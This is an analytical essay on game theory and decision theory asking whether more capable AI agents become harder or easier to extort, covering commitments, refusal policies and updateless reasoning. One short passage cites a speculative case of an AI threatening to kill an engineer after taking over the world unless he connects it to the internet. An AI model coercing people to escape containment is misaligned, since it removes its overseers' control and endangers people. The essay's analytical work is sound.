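# Whether more capable AI agents become harder or easier to extort

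## What extortion is and what makes a threat pay

Extortion is getting something from another party by threatening to harm it. Game theorists have analysed it since the 1950s, mostly with states, firms and criminals in mind. Their analysis can now also be applied to AI agents, which are software systems that pursue goals by taking actions of their own. Such agents can negotiate, spend money and hold passwords for people and companies, so a person or another agent may come to threaten them. Greater capability could make an agent either harder or easier to extort. A more capable agent may be better at resisting threats, but it may also own more that is worth taking, grasp sooner what a threat would do to it, and face more capable opponents.

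Extortion means threatening to do something one would not otherwise want to do, in order to make another agent give something up. The agent that makes the threat is the extorter, and the agent that faces it is the target. The target can yield, which means meeting the demand, or refuse. If the target refuses and the extorter does what it threatened, the result is a carried-out threat, and both sides lose. Many writers call all of this "blackmail", but *Blackmail / Extortion* (Ravid and Raemon, 2020) uses that word only for threats to reveal information.

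### Threats, warnings and hard bargains

The words "would not otherwise want to perform" separate a threat from a warning. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, a founding work on bargaining and deterrence, suggests the word "warning" for when a speaker reports what he would do anyway. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, because he would call them anyway. If he says he will shoot, he is making a threat, because he would rather not shoot when the moment comes. This is a standing problem for the extorter, who has nothing left to gain by carrying out the threat once the target has refused, and the target knows this.

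Stuart Armstrong's *Extortion and trade negotiations* defines extortion by comparing outcomes with a default, which is what happens if the extorter makes no threat. The extorter must like the target's yielding best of all, the target must like yielding less than the default, and carrying out the threat must leave the extorter worse off than dropping it. Plenty of ordinary haggling meets these conditions, since each side keeps threatening to walk away. A threat is extortion only if carrying it out would also leave the target worse off than the default. A buyer who walks out of a shop is not extorting the seller, because the seller is no worse off than before the buyer came in.

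Deterrence also uses threats, but to keep someone from acting. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a reprint of a 1959 lecture, treats both deterrence and blackmail as coercion, in which the victim resists or complies and the threatener accepts or punishes. The usual distinction is that a target that heeds a deterrent keeps what it had, while one that yields to extortion loses something.

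All of this depends on what counts as the default, and people disagree about that. The natural candidate is what would have happened if the two parties had never dealt with each other. This works for the shop but fails in other cases. Armstrong imagines two people, one with water and one with food, who will both die unless they trade. If death is the default, no price either of them names can count as extortion, which is hard to accept. In the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans took a Cuba without nuclear missiles as the default, while the Soviet government started from any country's right to station missiles on an ally's soil, as the Americans were doing in Turkey. The default is also unclear when a photographer sells an adulterous couple the pictures he took of them. This looks like plain blackmail, but if they wandered into a shot of something else, he is charging a fee for suppressing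 it.

Ginsburg and Shechtman write in *Blackmail* that the legal literature also has no definition of blackmail that meaningfully separates it from hard bargaining. They observe that a key employee may lawfully threaten to quit unless his wages rise, even when his employer is at its most vulnerable.

An AI agent that means to refuse extortion but accept hard bargains cannot tell the two apart from the payoffs alone. Suppose the agent has come to depend on a supplier of computing time, and the supplier now threatens to cut off the service unless it is paid an extra 10. Cutting off the service would cost the agent 30 and the supplier 2 in lost business. The demand is hard bargaining if the baseline is the day before they first dealt with each other, but extortion if the baseline is yesterday, and the payoffs are the same either way. Tobias Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* makes the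 general point that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over the gains from trade. Part of the difference, he argues, is that paying an extorter encourages others to make threats, whereas a successful bargain encourages others to trade.

### The two calculations

Whatever one calls it, a threat either pays or does not, and five quantities settle the matter. Let *d* be the value of the demand, which the extorter gains and the target loses if the target yields. Let *h* be the harm that execution does to the target and *c* its cost to the extorter. Let *q* be the probability that the target yields, and *e* the probability that the extorter executes a threat that the target has refused. Compared with making no threat at all, the extorter comes out ahead on average when

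*q* × *d* > (1 − *q*) × *e* × *c*.

A target that looks only at the threat in front of it compares a certain loss of *d* with an expected loss of *e* × *h*, and yields when

*e* × *h* > *d*.

Take the supplier's numbers, *d* = 10, *h* = 30 and *c* = 2, and let the extorter be certain to execute, so that *e* = 1. The target loses 10 by yielding and 30 by refusing, so it yields. The extorter profits whenever 10*q* exceeds 2(1 − *q*), which is to say whenever *q* exceeds 1/6. It can absorb nearly five refusals for every success. The bar is this low because, as Schelling notes, a promise costs its maker something when it succeeds and a threat when it fails, so the extorter pays *c* only in the failures. (The inequality leaves out any cost of making the threat in the first place, such as preparation or a damaged reputation, and that cost would raise the bar.)

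Schelling worked out both conditions in a different notation and used them to show that an extorter need not threaten certain execution. With the numbers above, any *e* over 1/3 is enough to make a target yield if it considers only the present threat. Suppose that only one target in ten yields, perhaps because the others misread the message or have preferences such that no threat of this size could change their decision. A threat of certain execution is then unprofitable, with an expected gain of 1 and an expected loss of 1.8. If the extorter commits to executing the threat with probability 0.4, the expected loss drops to 0.72 and the threat is profitable again. Schelling assumes that the share of refusals does not depend on *e*, but grants that this is a special case. Where targets differ by degrees in what they fear, a weaker threat will also make fewer of them yield.

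The two inequalities contain different *e*'s, because the extorter's cost depends on what it will actually do, while the target's choice depends on what the target believes the extorter will do. A perfect bluffer, whom everyone believes and who never carries out a threat, profits at any *q* above zero. Most of the classical writing on threats concerns how to raise the believed *e* when carrying out the threat would be plainly irrational. Ellsberg lists four ways: binding oneself irrevocably, putting up a forfeit that one loses by backing down, leaving the victim unsure what the rational course would be, and being or appearing irrational.

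### Commitment and the game of Chicken

Binding oneself is the method that matters most for software. A commitment binds one's own later conduct, and it is credible when the other side has good reason to believe it will hold. Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer (2007), in *Commitment and Extortion*, give a small example of a conditional commitment. Two players would each get 2 if both played their best moves. One of them announces a binding rule in advance. If the other makes its usual move, the announcer's reply will leave both with 0. If it makes a different move, the reply will give it 1 and the announcer 3. The other player prefers 1 to 0, so it gives way, and the announcer gains at its expense without having to carry out the punishment. Harrenstein and colleagues use "extortion" as a technical term for any set of such commitments, including promises, in which each player in turn binds itself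 as well as it can. They prove that going first never hurts in two-player games with conditional commitments, but sometimes does with three players.

So each side has a reason to commit first, which gives extortion much of the structure of Chicken, a game in which two drivers head straight for each other. Each wants the other to swerve, and a crash is the worst outcome for both. A driver should keep going if he expects the other to swerve, and swerve if he expects the other to keep going. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, one favouring each driver, and the payoffs alone don't determine which occurs. A driver can win by visibly losing the ability to turn. In Schelling's version, one driver speeds up until he can no longer stop, and the other has to give way once he realises this.

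With the numbers of the running example, and the extorter's result written first, the choice whether to bind oneself looks like this:

| | Target has not bound itself | Target has bound itself to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Extorter has not bound itself** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Extorter has bound itself to execute** | 10, −10 | −2, −30 |

The stable outcomes are the bottom left cell, where the extorter collects, and the top right, where the extorter expects refusal and makes no threat. The bottom right, where the extorter threatens and the target refuses, corresponds to the crash in the drivers' game. The one difference from that game is that the target never wins anything. By committing to refuse, it can at best keep what it already has.

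Both sides may commit before either learns of the other's move. Schelling calls this an "unhappy possibility" and says that knowing about it discourages people from committing at all. Harrenstein and colleagues describe a similar case, in which two players commit without convincing each other and both end up with nothing.

### What makes extortion feasible

Baumann's *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* offers three ratios as a rough test. It suggests that extortion works well only if the extorter stands to gain more than it risks (*d*/*c* above 1), the target's loss from yielding is smaller than the further loss it would suffer by refusing (*d*/(*h* − *d*) below 1), and carrying out the threat would hurt the target more than the extorter (*h*/*c* above 1). In the running example the ratios are 5, 0.5 and 15, so all three favour the extorter.

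Comparing how much execution hurts each side adds nothing to the other two ratios, though, because if *d* is larger than *c* and *h* is more than twice *d*, then *h* must be more than twice *c*. Schelling also argued that a threat need not hurt the target more than its maker. If *c* is raised to 40 in the example, execution hurts the extorter more than the target, but the threat still pays against a target that yields more than four times in five. A high *c* affects the threat through *e*, by making execution harder to believe in.

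Most of the other factors on Baumann's list also work by changing one of the five quantities. A counterthreat raises *c*. In his example, Alice demands $1,000 from Bob and can destroy $10,000 of his at a cost to herself of $500. If Bob is sure to respond by destroying $2,000 of hers, carrying out the threat would cost her $2,500, which is more than she is demanding. Onlookers make yielding worse for the target than losing *d* alone, because they may become the next extorters. A target that can hide what it cares about lowers *h*, since the extorter cannot find the threat that would hurt most, and one that can pretend to comply lowers what the extorter gains. If the threat would be carried out long after the conflict is over, the extorter will struggle to show that it would bother, which lowers the believed *e*. *q* depends on the whole population, and extorters gain little from threats where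 most agents refuse, as the next section discusses.

### What "more capable" could mean

None of the five quantities is capability. Several separate abilities affect them, and an agent can have one without the rest.

The simplest capability is the power to harm. It lets an extorter raise *h*, and if *h* rose from 30 to 300, a target that saw just a one-in-thirty chance of execution would find yielding as good as refusing. It also lets a target make counterthreats. The ability to bind oneself lets an extorter raise *e* and a target lower *q*. Such commitments do little unless the other side can see them, so the ability to show one's reasoning, for instance by opening one's code to inspection, counts as a separate capability. The ability to predict others lets an extorter estimate *q* before it risks anything and lets a target judge whether the extorter would carry out the threat. Holding to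 a policy means being able to keep refusing even when yielding would be better at the time. Learning quickly matters when the same agents meet repeatedly, because *q* and *e* then change with experience.

Baumann describes a speculative case in which an AI system threatens to kill an engineer after it takes over the world unless he connects it to the internet now. The system has enormous power to harm and may be able to simulate the engineer in detail, but it may be unable to commit to the threat, because after taking over it would have no further reason to hurt him.

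Some abilities can make a target easier to extort. Schelling thought that a target's best protection might be "genuine ignorance, obstinacy, or simple disbelief", because an extorter who can see that a threat will not sway the target has no reason to make it. An agent that becomes better at understanding threats loses this protection and will need another.

The effect of greater capability also depends on whose abilities grow. In the running example, if the extorter learns to execute its threat at half the cost, *q* needs to exceed only 1/11. If instead the target acquires a sure means of striking back that costs the extorter 18, the threshold rises from 1/6 to 2/3. If both happen, the threshold is 19/29, or about 0.66, so the target keeps nearly all of its gain. Other pairs of abilities would give different results. Baumann finds no clear answer about the effect of better prediction, even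 in the extreme case where two agents can read each other's code and simulate each other perfectly. The extorter might foresee a refusal and make no threat, or it might just as plausibly bind itself to execute the threat, and the target, foreseeing that, would pay.

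## Policies of refusing threats, and of sometimes yielding

In the running example, a target that considers only the current threat will pay the supplier, because it loses 10 by paying and 30 by refusing. A target can often do better by deciding how to respond before anyone threatens it. Such an advance decision is called a refusal policy, and the simplest one is to refuse every time.

### How refusing in advance protects

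A policy of refusing protects the target by making threats unprofitable. The supplier gains from a threat, on average, only if *q*, the probability that the target yields, is above 1/6, so it has to estimate *q* before threatening. If the target always refuses, *q* is zero and a threat would lose the supplier 2. The supplier therefore makes no threat, and the target keeps its 10 without suffering the harm of 30 that it was willing to risk.

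The essay *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* describes a similar case, in which a near-perfect predictor knows someone's embarrassing secret and could demand $100 for keeping it. Making the threat leaves the predictor slightly worse off, so it threatens only people it expects to pay and leaves alone anyone who has committed to not paying. *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists*, a page from the online reference work Arbital, describes a hypothetical organisation run by software whose public code shows that it will never give in to blackmail.

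Public code matters because a refusal policy does nothing if the extorter doesn't know about it. The supplier will threaten a secret refuser as readily as anyone else, and both will then lose. Even a slightly noisy view of the policy might be a problem. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that the advantage of committing first disappears once the other player's view of the commitment contains slight noise. A player who already expects a certain move will treat any contrary signal as an error, so a supplier convinced that the target pays would dismiss a faint sign of refusal. But *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* traces the result to the assumption that neither player randomises. Without that assumption, Bagwell's game has another equilibrium in which the first mover keeps nearly all of its advantage, provided the noise is small. The experiment in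 *Perfect versus imperfect observability* also found no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players. A refusal policy can therefore probably work even if the extorter's view of it is slightly noisy.

The target must also actually follow the policy. Once the threat has been made, yielding harms the target less than refusing, and an extorter that expects the target to yield at that point will go ahead. The next section discusses why an agent would hold firm. Finally, the extorter must be one that drops threats that don't benefit it, and the target has little control over that.

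### Yielding just seldom enough

A target that always refuses can suffer heavy losses if a threat arrives anyway, through a mistake or an honest disagreement about who owes what. Graded refusal is meant to reduce those losses. The target yields some of the time, with a probability just low enough that the threatener still can't expect to gain from the threat.

The idea of sometimes yielding comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. In *Ultimatum Game* (2016), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and decision theory, considers a responder who thinks that $5 each is fair. If she accepts any offer, a proposer who can predict her will offer very little. If she rejects everything under $5, she gets nothing from a proposer who honestly believes that $4.99 is fair. Yudkowsky suggests that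 she accept low offers with a probability that leaves the proposer slightly worse off, on average, than a fair offer would.

Suppose the proposer offers $4 and would keep $6. If the responder accepts with probability *p*, the proposer gets 6*p* dollars on average, which is less than the fair $5 when *p* is below 5/6. Yudkowsky's formula sets the probability of accepting an offer of *x* dollars at (5/(10 − *x*))^1.01, or about 83% for $4. Because the exponent is slightly above 1, the proposer's average falls a little further with each extra dollar it tries to keep.

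Mikhail Samin's *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them* extends this to threats in general. A reader suggested another rule that also gives the proposer no reason to make low offers, but it accepts $4 only 40% of the time. Samin replied that accepting with probability 5/6 is better because it is the highest probability that doesn't make the responder exploitable.

Samin's main example is a game of Chicken. If both drivers swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, he gets −1 and the other gets 5. If neither swerves, they crash and each gets −100. Samin takes 2 as the fair result, which is what each would average if they tossed a coin to decide who swerves. If one driver commits to going straight and the other swerves with probability *p*, the committed driver averages 5*p* − 100(1 − *p*), or 105*p* − 100. To keep this below 2, the other driver should swerve with a probability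 just under 102/105, or about 97%.

In the running example there is no deal to share, and the extorter gets 0 if it makes no threat. The limit is therefore the point at which the extorter starts to gain from making a threat, and the target can yield with a probability just under 1/6.

All three results come from one formula. Let *b* be what the extorter would get without the threat, *g* what it gets if the target yields, and *c* what it loses if the target refuses. The threat fails to pay as long as

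*p* < (*b* + *c*) / (*g* + *c*).

| | *b* | *g* | *c* | Yield with just under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Offer of $4 out of $10** | 5 | 6 | 0 | 5/6 (83%) |
| **Samin's game of Chicken** | 2 | 5 | 100 | 102/105 (97%) |
| **Running example** | 0 | 10 | 2 | 1/6 (17%) |

The probabilities differ so much because the extorter's losses from refusals have to cancel its gains from successes. In Chicken, one crash outweighs the gains from many victories, so a rare refusal is enough. In the running example, the supplier loses only 2 when the target refuses and gains 10 when it yields, so the target has to refuse five times out of six. If the supplier lost 100 by carrying out the threat, the target could yield 91% of the time; if it lost 0.1, only 1%. A rejected proposer in the ultimatum game loses no money it already had, but it forfeits the $5 that a fair offer would have brought. An extorter with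 no honest deal to give up risks only what it would lose by carrying out its threat.

So graded refusal helps a great deal in some games and hardly at all in others. A driver who follows Samin's rule against a committed opponent loses about 4 on average, while one who never swerves loses 100. In the running example, a target that yields one time in six loses 26.7 on average when a threat arrives, compared with 30 for a target that always refuses. Yielding sometimes reduces the target's losses only when threats arrive despite the policy. An extorter that predicts well and cares about its payoffs makes no threat at any *q* below 1/6, so the two policies do equally well against it.

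The permitted probability of yielding falls further if the threatener follows Schelling and threatens to act only with some probability. If the supplier would cut off the service with probability 0.4, it loses 0.8 on average when the target refuses, so the target may yield only 7% of the time.

### How far under

If the target yields with probability exactly 1/6, the supplier is indifferent between threatening and not, and a small error or whim could lead it to threaten. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) studies this problem in games where one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. In almost all such games, a best commitment that involves randomising is unstable, meaning that an opponent that departs slightly from its own best response can leave the committed player much worse off. The target therefore has a reason to keep its probability of yielding well below 1/6. In the running example,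 if the target yields one time in ten, the supplier loses 0.8 on average by threatening, while the target's own average loss if threatened rises only from 26.7 to 28.

A wider margin also helps when the extorter has to learn the policy from the target's record. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) finds that a commitment that would be ideal if the other side knew it exactly can be far from ideal when they have seen only a limited number of moves. Suppose the supplier knows how the target answered ten earlier threats and estimates *q* as the share to which it yielded. A target that yields with probability 1/6 will have yielded at least twice about 52% of the time, so the supplier will usually conclude that a threat is worth making. If the probability is 1/10, this happens 26% of the time, and if the target always refuses, it never happens. Always refusing is the easiest policy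 to recognise from a record, which partly makes up for its harshness.

The target must also draw its lot only once per demand. If the supplier can repeat its demand without ever carrying out the threat, and the target draws again each time, at least one of ten demands will succeed with a probability of 84%. Readers of Samin's post found a similar weakness in the ultimatum game. A proposer can offer $1, with roughly an even chance of keeping $9, and then offer an even split if the responder refuses. This earns the proposer about $7 on average. Samin's remedy is to reject every opening offer from someone who makes second offers, explain the policy, and apply the lottery only to the final offer. One reader objected that people sometimes improve an offer because they have learned something new, and that the responder can't always tell this from a tactic.

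### When the payoffs or the fair outcome are in doubt

The formula requires numbers that a target may not have. Samin advises a target that knows nothing about the other side's payoffs to refuse, and one that knows a little to yield only at a rate it is sure won't reward the threat. Suppose the target believes the supplier would lose 2 by cutting off the service, when it would actually lose 0.5. If the target yields one time in six, the supplier makes an average profit of 1.25 per threat. An extorter therefore has a reason to exaggerate how much it would lose by carrying out its threat.

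Carrying out a threat could even benefit the extorter. It can build a reputation for ruthlessness and make later threats more credible, as *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out, although Baumann expects the effect on reputation to be bad for the extorter in most cases. If the extorter gains by carrying out the threat, refusing can't discourage it, and the supposed threat is closer to what Schelling called a warning. A reader of Samin's post gives the example of a bank that will repossess a house unless the owner pays the mortgage. An owner who refuses will lose the house, because the bank is better off taking it. Samin agrees that this is not a threat, unless somebody deliberately made the bank want to repossess houses in order to make people pay. A target with little information can therefore safely refuse all threats only if it can at least tell them from warnings.

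The value of *b* is also open to dispute. In plain extortion it is zero, but whether a case is plain extortion depends on the default, and the supplier may sincerely think it deserves a higher price. If the target concedes that a fair settlement would give the supplier 5, it can yield with a probability just under 7/12, but if it concedes nothing, the probability must stay under 1/6. So two careful agents with identical payoff tables could respond very differently.

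In the ultimatum game, some disagreement about fairness does little damage, because a responder who wants $5 still accepts $4 most of the time. *Cooperative Oracles* proves a more general result for agents that each have a set of outcomes in which they don't feel exploited. If each agent has an acceptable response to whatever the others do, and these responses vary continuously in a certain sense, then some outcome is acceptable to all of them, though it may be a poor one. In one example, two players could get 1 each by cooperating fully, but each thinks that it should get 1.1 and the other 0.8. As its own share falls below 1.1, each player also insists that the other's share shrink slightly. The best outcome that both accept gives them about 0.77 each, which is less than the 0.8 that each was at first willing to give the other.

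Another reader of the post asks whether an agent should revise its idea of fairness when others keep rejecting it. If it does, a stubborn opponent can train it to accept less, but if it doesn't, the losses in complicated dealings could be almost as large as those from never giving in. Samin would allow revision among children who are still learning what their peers find fair, but probably not between strangers with alien values, and never towards a lopsided split. These limits protect the agent from manipulation but do not reduce the losses. When both sides are committed to incompatible ideas of fairness, the result can be open conflict, which a later section covers.

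### Extorters that threaten regardless

Refusal deters only extorters that change their behavior when they expect it. Suppose the target faces 100 potential extorters with the payoffs of the running example and cannot tell them apart. Twenty are unresponsive, meaning they threaten anyone and always carry out the threat, while the other 80 threaten only targets that pay. A target that always yields loses 10 to each extorter, or 1,000 in all, while one that always refuses has 20 threats carried out against it at a loss of 30 each, or 600 in all. If 40 of the extorters were unresponsive, always refusing would lose 1,200 and always yielding would still lose 1,000. The two policies lose the same amount when a third of the extorters are unresponsive, and graded refusal raises that share only to about three in eight.

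Samin advises against making an exception for unresponsive extorters, and says to treat even a stone with "Threat" written on it like any other extorter. One reader objected that a driver swerves when a boulder rolls towards him, and would do the same for a charging animal too simple to model his thoughts. If that is right, extorters have a reason to make themselves look like boulders. Samin replied that whether to swerve depends on whether swerving brings more boulders. The driver should get out of the way of a natural boulder, which comes down the hill whatever drivers do, but not of one that somebody sent because drivers swerve. Yudkowsky draws the same distinction between a field that yields an "unfair" amount of grain, which no farmer should reject, and a robot that somebody designed to refuse anything under $9. He says one should offer the robot $9 at most 55% of the time.

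Another objection is that the right reply may depend on whether the extorter predicted how this particular target would respond. If it did, and threatened only because it foresaw a payment, a disposition to refuse would have prevented the threat. If it never considered the target, refusing prevented nothing and leaves the target 30 worse off. On this view, a target should refuse more often when the extorter has predicted it accurately. Samin answers that this makes no difference. An extorter that made itself as unresponsive as a boulder because it expected agents in general to swerve is still exploiting how agents respond, so they should not swerve.

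This seems right as advice to agents collectively, because if they all made exceptions for extorters that hadn't looked, extorters would stop looking. It is weaker as advice to a single target, whose refusal only slightly changes what extorters expect of agents in general unless many other agents decide as it does. The target also has to know why the boulder is there, which an extorter would hide.

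The extorter can also use the same reasoning against its target. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* discusses the advice to commit to a fair demand and reject unfair ones in proportion to their unfairness. The advice works if nearly everyone adopts it, or if the others choose their best reply to it. But an agent that follows it deliberately ignores its opponent's policy to avoid exploitation, and the opponent may ignore the agent's policy for a similar reason. It may expect enough targets to give in to an unconditional demand.

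The theory behind these proposals has not settled the matter either. Samin and Yudkowsky both rely on logical decision theory, in which an agent considers which output of its decision procedure would have the best results, not only what its present act would cause. Arbital describes a game in which either player can press a button that costs both of them $100. If an opponent will press the button unless the agent commits to unconditional cooperation, the theory's written formula picks unconditional cooperation as the best available policy, and the agent in effect surrenders. Arbital says the agent clearly ought to refuse, at least often enough to remove the extorter's gain, but lists deriving this from a general principle as an open problem.

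### Extorters that misread the target

An extorter may care about its payoffs and still misjudge how likely the target is to yield. If the supplier estimates *q* at 0.3 when the target always refuses, the supplier expects to gain 1.6 but instead loses 2, and the target loses 30.

Such mistakes are likely where refusers are hard to tell from more pliable agents, whom Yudkowsky calls "doves". Suppose that ordinary responders in the ultimatum game accept $3 with a probability of 70%. The proposer would then average $4.90, less than a fair offer would bring. But if doves accept $3 with a probability of 90% and make up more than one in 14 responders, the low offer earns more on average against a responder picked at random. A responder may then need to refuse more often than the formula suggests, to make up for the doves. Yudkowsky offers this as a possible reason why people in experiments reject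 low offers so often. In one set of results he cites, they accepted $4 in 79% of cases, close to his formula, but $1 in only 20%, where the formula would give about 55%.

### What greater capability changes

A more capable target should find much of this easier. It can estimate more accurately what an extorter would lose by carrying out a threat, keep to a chosen probability of yielding, and work out how large a margin it needs. If it runs on software that others can inspect, it may be able to prove what its policy is instead of relying on a record of past replies. The power to strike back also lets it be more lenient, because the extorter then loses more by carrying out a threat. A more capable extorter can also help the target, since an extorter that predicts well makes fewer threats by mistake.

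None of this makes the two sides agree on what is fair, or makes an extorter care how the target will respond. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* argues that there is no obvious guarantee that growing capability will solve bargaining problems, because these problems come from other agents rather than from nature. The best way to bargain depends on the other party, so capable agents with different histories may settle on different methods.

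The tools that make a refusal believable also help the extorter. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* notes that credible commitments and transparency can stabilise agreements but also make threats more efficient. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that giving AI agents the means to commit, so that they can trust one another, may also enable credible threats and extortion. The target can also afford to yield less often as the extorter gets better at carrying out threats. If the supplier's cost fell from 2 to 0.2, the target could yield to at most one in 51 threats, which is almost the same as never yielding.

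## Updateless reasoning and whether capable agents would adopt it

A refusal policy is useless if the target drops it when a threat arrives. Once the supplier in the running example has made its threat, paying is cheaper, however firmly the target planned to refuse.

An updateless agent chooses the policy that looked best before it knew its present situation, and follows that policy even when yielding to a threat now looks better. Philosophers disagree about whether this is rational. Whether agents will start to reason this way as they become more capable is a separate question.

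### Causal, evidential and updateless decision theory

An agent following causal decision theory chooses the act with the best effects, while one following evidential decision theory chooses the act it would be most pleased to learn it had chosen. The two theories usually recommend the same act, but they disagree in Newcomb's problem, which *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses to compare them. An open box holds $1,000, and a closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has filled the closed box only if she expected the agent to take that box alone.

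A causal agent takes both boxes, reasoning that the closed box is already full or empty and that taking both makes it $1,000 richer either way. The predictor usually foresees this and leaves the closed box empty, so the agent gets only $1,000. An evidential agent takes only the closed box, because agents that do so average $990,000 while those that take both average $11,000.

Both theories treat what the agent has observed as settled. Updateless decision theory instead compares whole policies, meaning rules for what to do in each possible situation, and scores them using the beliefs the agent held before it observed anything. Yudkowsky and Soares's own proposal, functional decision theory, belongs to the same family as the logical decision theory described earlier. It also has the agent choose the best output for its decision procedure, given that an accurate predictor's model of the agent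 will produce the same output.

Counterfactual mugging shows what updateless reasoning requires of an agent. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $1,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $450, and a policy of not paying has an expected value of $0. Once the coin has landed tails, the agent can no longer win the $1,000, so paying only loses it $100. Causal and evidential agents therefore refuse, while an updateless agent pays because paying was the better policy before the toss. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, uses a version with $1 and $10 and concludes that the best act after tails is incompatible with having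 the best policy.

### The blackmail case

Yudkowsky and Soares apply this reasoning to a blackmailer who holds information that incriminates both herself and her target. She has written a program that will publish the information unless the target wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000, and she cannot stop the program once it is running. She predicts the target perfectly and starts the program only if she expects to be paid.

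Causal and evidential agents both pay, because by the time the letter arrives the choice is between losing $1,000 and losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer knows this, so she starts the program. A functional agent instead compares the policies of paying and refusing. If its policy is to pay, it will receive the letter and lose $1,000, whereas if its policy is to refuse, it will almost certainly never receive the letter, so it refuses.

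The conclusion depends on how often the blackmailer is wrong. If she mistakes a refuser for a payer 0.09% of the time, refusing loses $900 on average, and the functional agent still refuses. If the rate rises to 0.11%, refusing loses $1,100 on average and the agent pays. (The paper prints the second figure as 0.011%, apparently a slip, since the two policies break even at 0.1%.)

The break-even rate is *d*/*h*, the demand divided by the harm, if the supplier threatens every target that would pay. In the running example it is one third, which is also the share of unresponsive extorters at which always refusing stopped being worthwhile. If the supplier also misses payers as often as it misjudges refusers, payers lose slightly less on average, and the break-even rate falls to a quarter.

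An updateless agent would still give in to some threats. If the supplier could do harm of 300 instead of 30, an updateless target would refuse only if the supplier mistakenly threatened fewer than one in thirty refusers. An extorter's growing power to harm can therefore cancel the benefit to the target of the extorter's better predictions.

Another scheme also exploits evidential agents. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor who knows the truth sends her a letter asking for $1,000, but only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will not. An evidential agent who receives the letter pays, because paying is evidence that the house has no termites. Causal and functional agents refuse, because paying has no effect on whether there are termites. The scheme extracts money from an agent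 that treats good news as a reason to act, though it is not strictly extortion because the sender threatens no harm.

| | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Newcomb's problem** | Takes both boxes | Takes one box | Takes one box |
| **Counterfactual mugging, after tails** | Keeps the $100 | Keeps the $100 | Pays |
| **Blackmail by an accurate predictor** | Pays | Pays | Refuses |
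| **Termite letter** | Refuses | Pays | Refuses |

### Harm the agent could still avoid

Critics of functional decision theory, such as the philosophers Wolfgang Schwarz and William MacAskill, object that it makes an agent suffer harm it could easily avoid. Refusing to pay blackmailers may have been a good policy, but once a threat arrives, the agent can see that the policy has failed to prevent it. Even if the blackmailer errs only 0.09% of the time, an agent that follows the theory and receives a blackmail letter knows that the blackmailer has misjudged it, yet it still loses $1,000,000 rather than pay $1,000.

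Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the agent refuses in this situation and grant that this is odd. Their main defence is that we should judge a decision theory by how its followers fare on average. Suppose 100 suppliers each have a 5% chance of misjudging a refuser. A target that refuses will face about five threats and lose 150, while one that pays will lose 1,000. The refuser can't avoid those five losses by yielding only in those cases, because a supplier that foresaw this would threaten it every time.

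They also answer the objection that such an agent is deluded because it acts as if it could control a prediction that someone has already made. They reply that in a deterministic world a causal agent can take only one act, yet it also chooses by imagining that it takes others. Both theories therefore involve imagining things that can't happen, so the reply doesn't favour either. A critic can accept all the arithmetic and still hold that rationality concerns the act the agent now has to choose, not the policy it would have liked to have. Casper judges theories by which one an agent would want to commit to in advance, and notes that not everyone accepts this standard.

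The risk of extortion depends more on whether the target will refuse, and whether the extorter knows this, than on who is right about rationality. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge two difficulties that bear more directly on those questions. First, they claim superior results only for "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends on what the agent does in the problem at hand, and they have no formal definition of fairness. The claim doesn't cover an extorter that punishes an agent for having refused somebody else. Second, they have no general method for working out which things in the world depend on the agent's decision procedure. A target would need such a method to tell whether an extorter had really modelled it.

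### Which information to ignore

Martín Soto, a researcher who has studied updateless reasoning, raises a different objection. Every agent has to decide how much to let what it learns change its actions. An agent that lets it change them a lot can respond well to its situation, but others can exploit how it responds. An agent that lets it change them only a little is hard to exploit but may stick to a policy that does badly. Soto argues that no rule settles this tradeoff independently of the agent's beliefs. An updateless agent settles it using its starting beliefs, so agents that start with different beliefs may choose policies that clash.

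The running example shows how this could happen. Suppose the target initially believes that one supplier in ten will threaten it whatever its policy is. Refusing then loses 3 on average and yielding loses 10, so it decides always to refuse. The supplier initially believes that 30% of targets will yield to a threat that ignores their announced policies, so it expects to profit from threatening everyone and decides to do that. Each has chosen well given its own beliefs, but when they meet, the target refuses, the supplier carries out its threat, and both lose. Learning about each other beforehand wouldn't help, because each decided at the outset not to let such information change its conduct. The problem gets worse when both sides race to commit, as the next section discusses.

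Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent still learns freely, and responds to what it learns in the way its past self would have wanted. Information should therefore never hurt it unless another agent accepts a loss to punish it for knowing something.

Soto agreed with this description but did not think it answered the objection. He was concerned that an agent has to decide which acts should depend on which information before it knows what that dependence will lead to. He had seen no convincing argument that very intelligent agents would converge on compatible starting beliefs or ideas of fairness.

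Soto also considers the hope that such agents will be clever enough to coordinate. Intelligence helps most with tasks whose difficulty stays fixed. As a Go program improves, beating a human gets easier, but beating a copy of itself does not, because the copy improves too. Soto thinks bargaining is more like playing against a copy. As all the agents get smarter, they find more reliable ways to cooperate, but each also finds cleverer ways to take a larger share. He allows that cooperation might improve faster than exploitation, but that claim would need a separate argument.

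The argument gives a reason to doubt that greater capability will solve the problem, but it does not show that conflict will persist. Only one player can win a game of Go, whereas two agents can both benefit from avoiding a carried-out threat. The comparison with Go does fit the contest over which agent gives way, since one side's gain there is the other's loss.

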